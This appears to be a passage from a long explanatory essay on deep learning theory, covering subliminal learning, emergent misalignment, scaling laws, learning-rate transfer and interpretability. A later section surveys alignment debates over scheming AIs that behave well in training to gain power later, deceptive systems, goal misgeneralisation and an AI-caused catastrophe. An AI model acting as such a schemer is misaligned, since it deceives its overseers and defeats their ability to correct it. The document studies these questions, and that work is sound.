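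There is a more basic gap in the cat experiment. A teacher that merely receives an instruction has exactly the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and the theorem has nothing to say. (Fine-tuned teachers can also pass on preferences, and for them it does apply.)

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal values, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Across 16 animals, those whose vectors could directly change the model's stated preference were mostly the ones students learned to like. The explanation is incomplete, because cancelling the learned vector in the student removed only somewhat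 more than half of the effect.

A shared start also turns out not to be strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differed in their random starting weights before pretraining, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

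| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than 5 per cent of students above every control, so even the last row shows a tiny amount of transfer. Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, students of these models still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. In a second family of models, students acquired 5 to 36 per cent.

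### Regularisation makes it stronger

Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. They found the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

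Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank. With the rate tuned separately, the lowest ranks transferred most. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student in which all the weights had changed. But with 500,000 sequences the second kind of student acquired the preference strongly too, so LoRA is not necessary. (These figures use the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case.)

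Low rank is a form of regularisation, and other forms also worked. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference until Feng and colleagues added weight decay or a penalty on the weights' absolute values. It then roughly matched or beat an unpenalised rank-8 student. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times was a poor substitute for new ones.

Their explanation resembles the theory of competing circuits in grokking. A single shift towards the teacher's preference takes the place of the general circuit, and regularisation and extra data both favour that shift over memorising the sequences. Limiting the rank too tightly may still reduce transfer, since transfer peaked at ranks between 8 and 64 in a version of the MNIST experiment.

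A regulariser's effect depends on what it penalises. Soligo and colleagues kept misalignment narrow by penalising changes in the model's outputs, whereas limiting the size or rank of the weight changes made a hidden preference spread more. In the two-weight example, too, penalising squared weight changes favours the broad solution, while penalising changed answers elsewhere favours the narrow one.

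### Whether anyone saw it coming

Nobody seems to have published a prediction of either result. Betley told Quanta Magazine that emergent misalignment was "a totally accidental finding". The team had been studying whether models could describe their own behaviour, and began asking broader questions after a model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. The theorem about subliminal learning was published with the experiments, though its calculus is elementary and it could have been proved years earlier.

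Before fine-tuning begins, Li, Dai and colleagues can estimate which questions will get the most harmful answers, and Blank and colleagues can estimate which animals a student model will come to prefer. Both methods rank outcomes using measurements of the particular model. Neither predicts the rate of misalignment or the strength of the preference from the data and training settings alone.

Predictions about the training procedure have been less reliable. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Two other groups, Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, later produced it with plain stochastic gradient descent, using much higher learning rates. Feng and colleagues had set out to test whether regularisation would suppress the effect.

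## Does surprise show that no one understands training?

The results since 2016 suggest a simple argument:

1. If someone fully understood a procedure, it would not keep surprising them.
2. Training neural networks keeps surprising everyone who studies it.
3. So no one fully understands training.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second has to cover everyone, because the conclusion would be false if even one researcher had foreseen all the results. No one has claimed to have done so. A few people knew of double descent by 1990, but OpenAI's researchers found grokking by accident, and nobody seems to have published a prediction of emergent misalignment.

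### From "alchemy" to "primitive"

The complaint became famous in 2017, when the Google researcher Ali Rahimi and his co-author Ben Recht received an award at NIPS for an old paper on random features. (These are the fixed random waves that Belkin and colleagues used in 2018 to show double descent.) According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", meaning that it relied on more and more tricks that worked well but people understood very poorly.

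Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the message insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. Using only methods that theory already covers would be like looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than this suggests. LeCun was defending the use of poorly understood methods, and he conceded through his examples that understanding is missing at first. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods speed up research. He said the problem was more about teaching than theory, and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would teach newcomers what experienced model builders knew by intuition.

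VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes a critic, Gilbert, who rejects LeCun's comparison. He argues that engineers of the past, like the designers of a dam, built on natural science and so understood the underlying mechanisms. This is true of dams but not of early steam engines, which ran for over a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics.

François Chollet, also at Google, made a more specific complaint in a 2018 article that MindBlog (2018) excerpts. He said that researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells" and chose learning rates by their favourite methods without knowing why one worked better than another.

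By 2024, people who had discovered some of the surprises were telling MIT Technology Review similar things. Boaz Barak, a co-author of *Deep Double Descent*, said many in the field compared it to physics at the start of the twentieth century, with many results that nobody completely understood. Daniel Hsu, who had worked with Belkin on the 2018 double descent paper, thought researchers had better intuitions but were "still far from" explaining everything. Chiyuan Zhang answered "Kind of yes and no" when asked whether deep learning still required rethinking generalisation.

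In April 2026, Simon and colleagues called current understanding "primitive" in a paper whose title predicts that a theory will come. They wrote that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

Hardly anyone thinks researchers understand nothing. Belkin came closest when he told MIT Technology Review that his theory had seemed to cover the basics, but that the arrival of models fluent in a hundred languages had shown that "we understand nothing at all." He was laughing when he said it, and in the same article he said, "Obviously, we're not completely ignorant."

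### What a surprise can show

People can know the rules of a procedure and still be surprised by what happens. A chess player who knows every rule can lose to a combination they did not see coming. Engineers know the equations for flowing water but cannot calculate where every eddy in a pipe will go. People also know the rules of training exactly, because they wrote them. As *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026) points out, this reverses the usual order in physics, where researchers tend to find special cases first and the general laws later.

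Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar take this further in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They note that any result in deep learning already has a perfect explanation, which is the complete list of calculations that produced it. The list accounts for every weight, but it contains no general principle that would help with another network. Nor can anyone use it to predict the result, since the only way to obtain the list is to run the training.

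So if understanding a procedure means knowing its rules, the first premise is false. It is more plausible if understanding includes foreseeing what the rules lead to, but nobody could foresee every detail, so the premise needs a limit on which surprises count. An example that Simon and colleagues take from physics suggests one. Whether the flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent depends on the Reynolds number:

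density × speed × pipe diameter / viscosity

The Reynolds number is about 20,000 for water moving at one metre per second through a pipe two centimetres wide, and about 3 for honey at the same speed. Flow usually becomes turbulent somewhere above 2,000, so an engineer would expect turbulence in the water and none in the honey. The engineer cannot predict a particular eddy in the water and would not be surprised by one, but turbulence in the honey would show that something was wrong with the theory.

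Most of the surprises in training are broad patterns that recur when other people repeat the experiment, such as double descent, grokking and training at the edge of stability. A good coarse theory should have led researchers to expect them, so they are better evidence of missing understanding than an unforeseen chess move is.

Surprise is still an imperfect measure of understanding, because it depends on what people expected. The networks that memorised random labels surprised people partly because textbooks had taught a bad rule about overfitting, and someone who had never learned the rule would have found them less strange. People also get used to things they cannot explain. Few researchers are now surprised when a larger language model reaches a lower loss, yet nobody can derive how fast the loss falls.

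### "Not fully" and "not at all"

The argument is also unclear about what no one understands. It cannot be how to compute the gradient, since none of the surprises came from a fault in backpropagation. The edge of stability was a surprise about the path the weights take during training, grokking about which solution training reaches and when, and emergent misalignment about how the model behaves on new inputs.

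It is easy to show that no one fully understands each of these three, because one repeatable pattern without an explanation is enough. Showing that no one understands them at all would require every existing theory to fail, and some have succeeded. Researchers can calculate the solution that gradient descent reaches in a linear model and the sharpness at which full-batch training levels off, and one group predicted the delay in grokking to within about 18 per cent on average.

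The more careful statements of the argument claim only that understanding is incomplete or scattered. When Imbue, the company where Simon works, announced the 2026 paper in *learning mechanics*, it described the machinery of training as completely legible in principle, but said that no "unified" framework explains why training works or what the resulting networks will do. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the field as a set of partly overlapping theories, each valid only under its own assumptions. For example, a theorem about lazy training can explain why very wide networks fit their data, but not how networks learn features.

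### Were the surprises really new?

Wilson thinks much of the surprise arose because people neglected older work. The bounds he uses to explain benign overfitting and double descent had existed for decades, and he writes that nobody would need to rewrite the textbooks if people had paid attention to what was already known. Alicia Curth told MIT Technology Review that there is a lot people don't understand about what happens when models grow, but that they already have all the mathematics they need to explain it.

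If Wilson is right, some of the best-known surprises show only that most researchers had overlooked something. That would weaken the claim that training keeps surprising everyone. But mathematics can be right without providing an explanation, as with the equations of fluid flow. Wilson's bounds also don't explain why training finds networks that compress well.

Wilson says he is not arguing that deep learning is fully understood. He ends with several properties that set neural networks apart, at least by degree. One is that they learn their own measure of similarity. Suppose the task is to estimate the angle at which a face is turned. Photographs of two people at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel. A method that compares pixels can estimate 60 degrees if it has seen many faces at 59 and 61. A network can learn internal features that are similar whenever the angles are similar,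 so it can estimate 60 degrees from examples at much more distant angles. Wilson says it is not entirely clear why networks are so efficient at this.

Another property is that a single network can be useful for many different tasks. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a series of measurements about as well as some models built for forecasting. Wilson's explanation is that networks tend to learn simple patterns and real data tends to contain them, but he still regards the range of tasks as unprecedented.

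Although Wilson removes some items from the list of mysteries, he adds others, including mode connectivity. This was a surprise because researchers had assumed that if they trained the same network twice from different starting weights, the two solutions would be separated by regions of high loss. In 2018 two groups found simple curves through the space of weights that joined such solutions while the training loss stayed close to zero. The networks along a curve make different predictions on new inputs.

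### Edge cases

Jeffares and van der Schaar object that the famous surprises hardly matter in practice. They call double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis edge cases, meaning results that challenge people's intuitions but rarely appear in real applications. The lottery ticket hypothesis dates from 2019, when Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted many of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. The smaller network matched the accuracy of the original. They proposed that every large network with random weights contains a small one, a winning ticket, that could be trained alone to the same accuracy. However, nobody has found a practical way to identify the ticket without first training the large network, and Frankle has since said that people should not be working on lottery tickets as a research area.

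Researchers have nevertheless given these results a lot of attention. By June 2025 the three papers that introduced them together had 7,272 citations, and 149 papers at the 2024 NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS) mentioned at least one of the three by name.

Jeffares and van der Schaar think that much of this work produces explanations that account for one curve and nothing else. To show how easy these are to produce, they invented one. They took networks that showed double descent or grokking, rounded the weights, and counted how many were prime numbers. The count followed test performance closely in both cases, though calculating it required no test labels. They added an absurd mechanism, in which training favours prime weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data. They conclude that an explanation should predict something beyond the results that inspired it.

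This is a good reason to distrust many published explanations. It is a weaker reply to the argument from surprise, because someone who fully understood training would understand its edge cases too. The objection that the surprises are irrelevant also does not apply to all of them. For example, networks commonly train at the edge of stability, and emergent misalignment appeared when researchers fine-tuned a widely used commercial model.

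Jeffares and van der Schaar also do not want researchers to abandon edge cases, which they value as a way to test general theories under extreme conditions with few resources. For instance, work on grokking led Prieto and colleagues to a version of the softmax that is less prone to rounding errors. Jeffares and van der Schaar respond to the objection that nobody can know beforehand which explanations will be useful by arguing that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

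### Scaling laws

Simon and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that theorists can already predict a good deal. Their evidence includes simplified models that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, and behaviour that many different networks share. But the most useful predictions for developers come from simple empirical laws and from rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate.

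The best-known empirical laws are neural scaling laws, which Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Within one family of models, the test loss falls as a power of the computation used for training:

loss = A × (computation)^(−a)

Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. A and a are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Suppose a is 0.05 and a small model reaches a loss of 4.00. Using 10 times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which gives 3.57. With 100 times as much, the loss is 3.18, and with 1,000 times as much it is 2.83. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

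Before 2017, few people would have expected the loss of such a complicated system to follow a simple curve. Nobody knows why it does, or what determines the exponent. Some researchers derive the exponent from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, others from the way a network packs many features into few units, and others from the mixture of common and rare skills in the task. It may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. No theory can reliably calculate the exponent for a realistic model before someone has trained smaller ones.

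*thoughts on learning mechanics* explains why such a calculation would be an important test. The exact value matters little in itself, but it depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. A theory that predicted it correctly without fitting would probably be right about how the three interact.

A scaling law also predicts only an average over all the text. In 2024, Lauro Langosco told MIT Technology Review that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it. Barak added that even afterwards it was hard to explain why particular abilities had appeared when they did. One idea is that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps, each from the model learning one skill. If so, researchers could predict the total without being able to predict the order in which the model learns the skills.

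### Learning rates that transfer

Chollet complained in 2018 that nobody knew why one learning rate was better than another. Theorists have since worked out part of the answer: how the best rate should change as a network gets wider.

A rough calculation for a hidden unit that adds up n inputs, each about 1 in size, shows why the learning rate has to change with width. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. The changes are coordinated, because each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, so together they change the unit's sum by about nη. With η = 0.001, the sum changes by about 1 per step if the unit has 1,000 inputs and by about 10 if it has 10,000. To keep the change the same, a network ten times as wide needs a tenth of the learning rate in these layers.

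The starting weights need a different correction. Their signs are random, so their contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n. Yang and Hu introduced the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, in 2021, which gives the right power of the width for each kind of layer and setting. They also showed that if training neither stalls nor blows up as the width grows, the network's features either stay frozen, as in lazy training, or keep adapting, as they do under μP.

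In 2022 Yang and colleagues tested μP on transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider with the standard settings, but hardly changed with μP. A developer can therefore save compute by searching for a good rate on a small model and using it on a large one.

The theory behind μP describes networks of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. On long runs, how weight decay is handled also matters. Developers cannot use μP to determine the best learning rate for the small model.

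A rule for batch size works in a similar way. Suppose a network takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each on a batch of 256 examples, with average gradients g₁ and g₂. Together, the steps move the weights by −0.1 × (g₁ + g₂). If the weights barely change between the two steps, one step with a rate of 0.2 on all 512 examples has almost the same effect, because the average gradient is now (g₁ + g₂)/2. So doubling the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves training nearly unchanged. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, theorists derived a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

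### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

These successes have something in common, which becomes clear from what researchers have to measure before they can make each prediction:

| Prediction | What researchers measure first | What they cannot yet derive |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a larger model | Losses of smaller models in the same family | The exponent |
| Best learning rate for a wider network | Best rate for a narrow network | The narrow network's best rate |
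| Learning rate for a larger batch | A good rate for a smaller batch | The smaller batch's rate |
| Sharpness at which full-batch gradient descent levels off | Nothing | Why the sharpness rises that far |

All but the last prediction extend a measurement from one setting to another. That is real knowledge, and engineers use the Reynolds number in the same way, with a threshold found by experiment. But this method works only for changes that the theory covers, such as making the same network wider, and it does not predict new kinds of behaviour.

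The choice of optimiser is one change that theory does not cover. Simon and colleagues say it remains "fundamentally unclear" why some optimisers work better than others, including why Adam and Muon consistently beat stochastic gradient descent on large language models. Developers find out which work better by running them against each other. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, whose author works on such questions, says that one can understand well how these optimisers move the weights and still not see why some lead to better generalisation. The author suspects that flatness is only a stand-in for some more basic property of good solutions.

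Critics consider this gap more serious. *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 response to Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, argues that theorists have mostly used their tools to "retrodict" results that experimenters had already found. The reviewer accepts μP as the notable exception, but adds that experiments or a very simple model could have produced such rules. The reviewer also says that engineers do not report finding academic theory useful for large language models.

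The rough calculation above is a simple model of this kind. But being easy to derive doesn't make a prediction less valuable, and the transfer of learning rates could have failed when Yang and colleagues tested it.

Explanations that come after the fact can also be valuable, provided they could have turned out wrong. Kepler and Boyle found their laws by observation, and others explained them later. The formula for the sharpness threshold, 2/η, has no adjustable constants, so its match with experiments done long afterwards is strong evidence. The theory of competing circuits led researchers to look for ungrokking, which nobody would otherwise have expected. A theory with several adjustable constants that reproduces one grokking curve has passed a much easier test, as the count of prime numbers shows. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers register their predictions before running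 experiments, which would make it easier to tell these kinds of explanation apart.

Simon and colleagues answer several doubts about whether a full theory is possible. One is that decades of work should have produced a theory already. They reply that deep learning has been successful for only a short time and that researchers now have far more to measure. Another is that language models are too complicated. They reply that partial theories, such as those of scaling and learning rates, are useful long before anyone can explain a whole model.

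In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, one reader suspects that theorists have been studying the wrong thing. If sophisticated theories of learning still explain so little about the best models, the reader argues, the missing explanation probably lies in the data. The reviewer replies that the theories of 2016 were sophisticated too, and that the random-label experiments had already shown that the data must matter. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of the data and a theory of how networks learn from it. Both seem necessary, because the same network generalises when trained on true labels but not on random ones, and different optimisers can reach different solutions from the same data.

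### Understanding the finished network

Even a complete theory of training might not explain how a particular network works. Simon and colleagues compare their field to physics and the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms to biology. *Quick Paper Review* objects that such a theory would offer no hope of understanding the algorithms any one network has learned. Conversely, researchers worked out how a small transformer adds numbers by rotation but could not predict when it would learn to do so.

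Some recent evidence suggests that large trained networks are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. For years, they believed that single neurons often responded to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

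Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire helped find the early evidence for this and now thinks that he and others misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports his preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of these sides have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

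The two estimates can't be used to measure how much clearer networks have become, because the tools, models and standards all changed between them. Cammarata also warns that the newer figures depend on how weak responses are treated and what counts as a single job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. The evidence from image classifiers is more controlled. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older network. When he retrained it with standard architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, he found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

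If these results hold up, they weaken the claim that no one understands what trained networks contain, but they do less to weaken the claim that no one fully understands training. Labels for every neuron would describe the solution that training reached without explaining why it reached that one. The labels alone also wouldn't show how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

Cammarata proposes one regularity in how neurons develop. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and says it accounts for most of the neurons that still seem to respond to unrelated things. So far he recognises this pattern by watching neurons develop, and he gives no way to predict what a neuron will respond to next.

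## How disputes about AI alignment depend on what training favours

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Training can correct a system only for what it does on the training examples, and systems with different aims may behave alike on all of them. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program they trained learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin. Both rules scored perfectly in training, so which one the program learned depended on the inductive bias of training, which is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that also fit the data. People who disagree about the dangers of AI often disagree about this bias, which nobody can yet derive for a large network.

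### Double descent as a warning

In *Inductive biases stick around*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) drew a worrying lesson from double descent. Beyond the interpolation threshold, every model fits the training data perfectly, so any further improvement must come from the bias of training. Hubinger took this bias to be roughly a preference for simplicity and concluded that larger models are in some sense simpler than smaller ones.

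The worry was about networks that themselves search for actions to serve an internal goal. A search procedure is a short rule that can replace many separate responses, so a strong bias towards simplicity in training might favour it. The same bias might favour a simple goal that coincides with the intended one only during training. More speculatively, it might favour a deceptive system, which behaves well in training in order to pursue another goal later.

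The commenter samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when people train far longer than necessary, and that with early stopping, bigger models and more data always help. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak, but thought that double descent still showed why bigger models are better. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments mostly support the objection, with one exception. Without the peak, Hubinger's inference is weaker, because a larger model may do better simply by fitting more of the real pattern.

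Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, expected powerful AI systems to have far more training data than their weights could fit, which would keep them below the threshold. Most language models have been pretrained with that much data. Shah added that the case for worrying about internal search should not depend on double descent.

Another commenter questioned the word "simple". A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, so a preference for smooth functions need not favour short programs such as search procedures. Wilson has since supported part of Hubinger's claim, by finding that larger networks reach solutions that depend on fewer directions in the space of weights. But that doesn't make them likelier to contain a search. In a plain feed-forward network each layer acts once per input, so ten rounds of search would need ten sets of weights, which is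 not compact at all. (Language models that write out their reasoning partly escape this limit, because they read their own earlier output.)

### Counting schemers

A better-known argument does not rely on double descent. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a "schemer" as an AI that seeks high reward in training as a way of gaining power later, and a "training saint" as one that pursues the goal that training rewards. If training rewards collecting gold coins, a saint has to value gold coins, but a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, because an AI with any of these goals might collect coins now to protect its goal and its chances of gaining power. Far more goals are therefore compatible with scheming, and the argument's conclusion is that training will select a schemer, other things being equal.

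Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and relies little on it, because training may favour one kind of system however few of that kind there are. In the same way, someone who likes Mexican food may pass ten Chinese restaurants to reach a Mexican one. He relies more on a "hazy" version. Training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think it won't happen. Both versions assume an AI that pursues goals, knows it is in training, cares about what happens afterwards and would gain by scheming. Carlsmith finds the last two assumptions much less clear than the assumption that the AI knows it is in training. The AI might not gain by scheming, for example, if further training changed the goal it was trying to protect.

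In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody, in which training should always produce networks that overfit because there are more of them than networks that generalise. The reasoning is that a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. A function picked at random from all those that fit the examples would do no better than guessing on new ones, as with the yes-or-no functions that Mingard and colleagues used, yet trained networks do generalise. Networks can also learn solutions that generalise badly. When Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for mistakes on held-out data, the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test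 where guessing scores 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

### What to count

Hubinger answered that one should count settings of the weights, not functions. Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. If a rule for addition takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings compute it. If a table of memorised sums takes up 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings contain it. By this count, the rule has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings as the table, and the parody fails. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope, adds that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free.

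The same arithmetic applies to goals. Suppose a saint needs 50 bits to specify its goal. In a schemer those bits can take any value, but it needs s extra bits of machinery for planning and deception. Schemers then outnumber saints by a factor of 2^(50 − s). With s = 20, that is about a billion to one. With s = 80, saints outnumber schemers by the same ratio.

Nobody has measured either number. Carlsmith thinks the saving on goals is probably small, because a capable AI will already have the relevant concepts and only has to point to one of them. Picking one concept out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, not 50. Byrnes would set s close to zero, arguing that the debate is about AIs that can already plan and deceive. Belrose and Pope would make s large. They argue, though only in outline, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer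 has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues.

The calculation also assumes that training finds each kind of solution in proportion to the number of weight settings that produce it. Experiments that drew weights at random roughly support this on small problems, but later experiments found that the optimiser also matters.

In his own reply, Carlsmith extended the restaurant analogy. If someone passes up a thousand cinemas to play golf, we learn little about where they will eat. Similarly, counting could fail to predict overfitting and still work for predicting goals. He also asked in what sense a schemer would be generalising badly, since it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. This seems to me the parody's main weakness, because a capable schemer would score well on any ordinary test, so the good test scores that refute the overfitting argument are not evidence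 against scheming. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about the biases of training would matter much more than the merits of counting.

### "Grown" systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most widely read case for alarm in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the behaviour is good enough, and nobody chooses the aims that result. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, summarises their thesis as the claim that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

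The book's website says an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training." A critic in the discussion below Belrose and Pope's piece objects that this neglects inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. Language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages, which the critic argues would not happen if the number of ways settled the matter. The critic also cites the coin game, where the program learned to fetch the coin when Langosco and colleagues moved it in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, although countless odder rules would also have fitted those episodes.

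A defender replied that no one meant an unweighted count, and argued that under any reasonable weighting, most of the solutions that training favours still differ from what people want. Yudkowsky had earlier pointed out that the simplest generalisation need not be the intended one. The case for alarm can therefore account for inductive bias, but it needs a claim about which solutions that bias favours, and the "many ways" argument does not provide one.

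Image classifiers show that training can be regular and still produce strange mistakes. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. The book goes further, suggesting that training the same AI twice might produce different preferences. Separately trained networks can be connected by low-loss paths, which suggests that runs have more in common than that. But the networks may still behave differently in new situations, where a powerful AI's preferences would matter most.

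### What ignorance supports

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show why ignorance gives no definite odds. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

| How to pick the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circumference | 1/3 |
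| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method spreads the probability evenly over a different thing, so the question has no answer until someone chooses a method. Likewise, the share of AIs that are friendly depends on whether one counts goals, programs or weights.

One reader replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any such space. The author answered that hardly any of the DNA that could build an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. On this view, the selection process matters more than the size of the space. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but distrusts anyone who predicts the motives of future AIs with certainty, "whether to justify optimism or pessimism".

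A confident forecast of catastrophe needs evidence that training leads away from human aims, and ignorance about training is not such evidence. Refuting a counting argument is also not enough to put the chance of scheming at 0.1 per cent, because a figure that low needs evidence that training leads away from scheming. The past decade brought both welcome surprises, such as the good generalisation of oversized networks, and unwelcome ones, such as emergent misalignment.

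### Who has to prove what

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5* supposes that advanced AIs pursue goals and understand their situation, that many goals would lead to scheming, and that schemers would do nearly as well as possible in training. It then asks why anyone would assume that training had produced something other than a schemer. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that at least part of an AI's design will have to rely on a theory that works on the first high-stakes attempt. He adds that without a mature science, institutions cannot reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. On this view, developers have to show that a system is safe before they build it.

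*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky and Soares, who in its view offer no theory that data could refute. Asking them for evidence that disaster will happen is reasonable, and so is asking developers for evidence that their systems are safe, but the two requests address different questions. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash is ample reason to ground an aircraft, even though it is no reason to predict that the aircraft will crash. Neither side can fully provide the evidence asked of it without knowing more about what training favours.

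### Singular learning theory

Timaeus, a research organisation announced in October 2023, studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Its founders, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, call this approach developmental interpretability in Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. Their aim, according to *Timaeus in 2024*, is to understand how training data leads to behaviour. The mathematics they use comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which covers models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

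Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the acceptable settings, meaning those whose loss is within ε of the solution's own, fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. In the earlier example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the solutions form a line, so the acceptable settings form a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, and λ is 1/2. If the data fixed both weights, the acceptable settings would form an ellipse whose area shrinks as ε, and λ would be 1. A low λ means that the weights can change in many ways with little increase in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that λ can differ between models with similar training losses.

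For an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it predicts the data, the theory says how λ affects the choice between solutions A and B. With n examples and losses L,

log odds of A over B ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

Suppose n is 10,000, the losses are equal, and λ is 3 for A and 3.5 for B. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of A. If A's loss were 0.001 higher than B's, the odds would be about 220 to 1 against A.

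In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used this idea to influence which of two rules a network learned. They trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different results for sequences such as ")(". Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change λ for each rule, then altered the data to raise λ for the rule they did not want. The most useful sequences were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When they retrained the networks, the proportion that learned each rule shifted.

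This is a small version of the alignment problem in which the researchers could use calculations to influence the outcome. But they knew both rules in advance, and nobody has a list of the aims that a large language model might acquire. Gradient descent is also not a Bayesian learner. Wang and Murfet call the match between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis, which their results support but do not prove.

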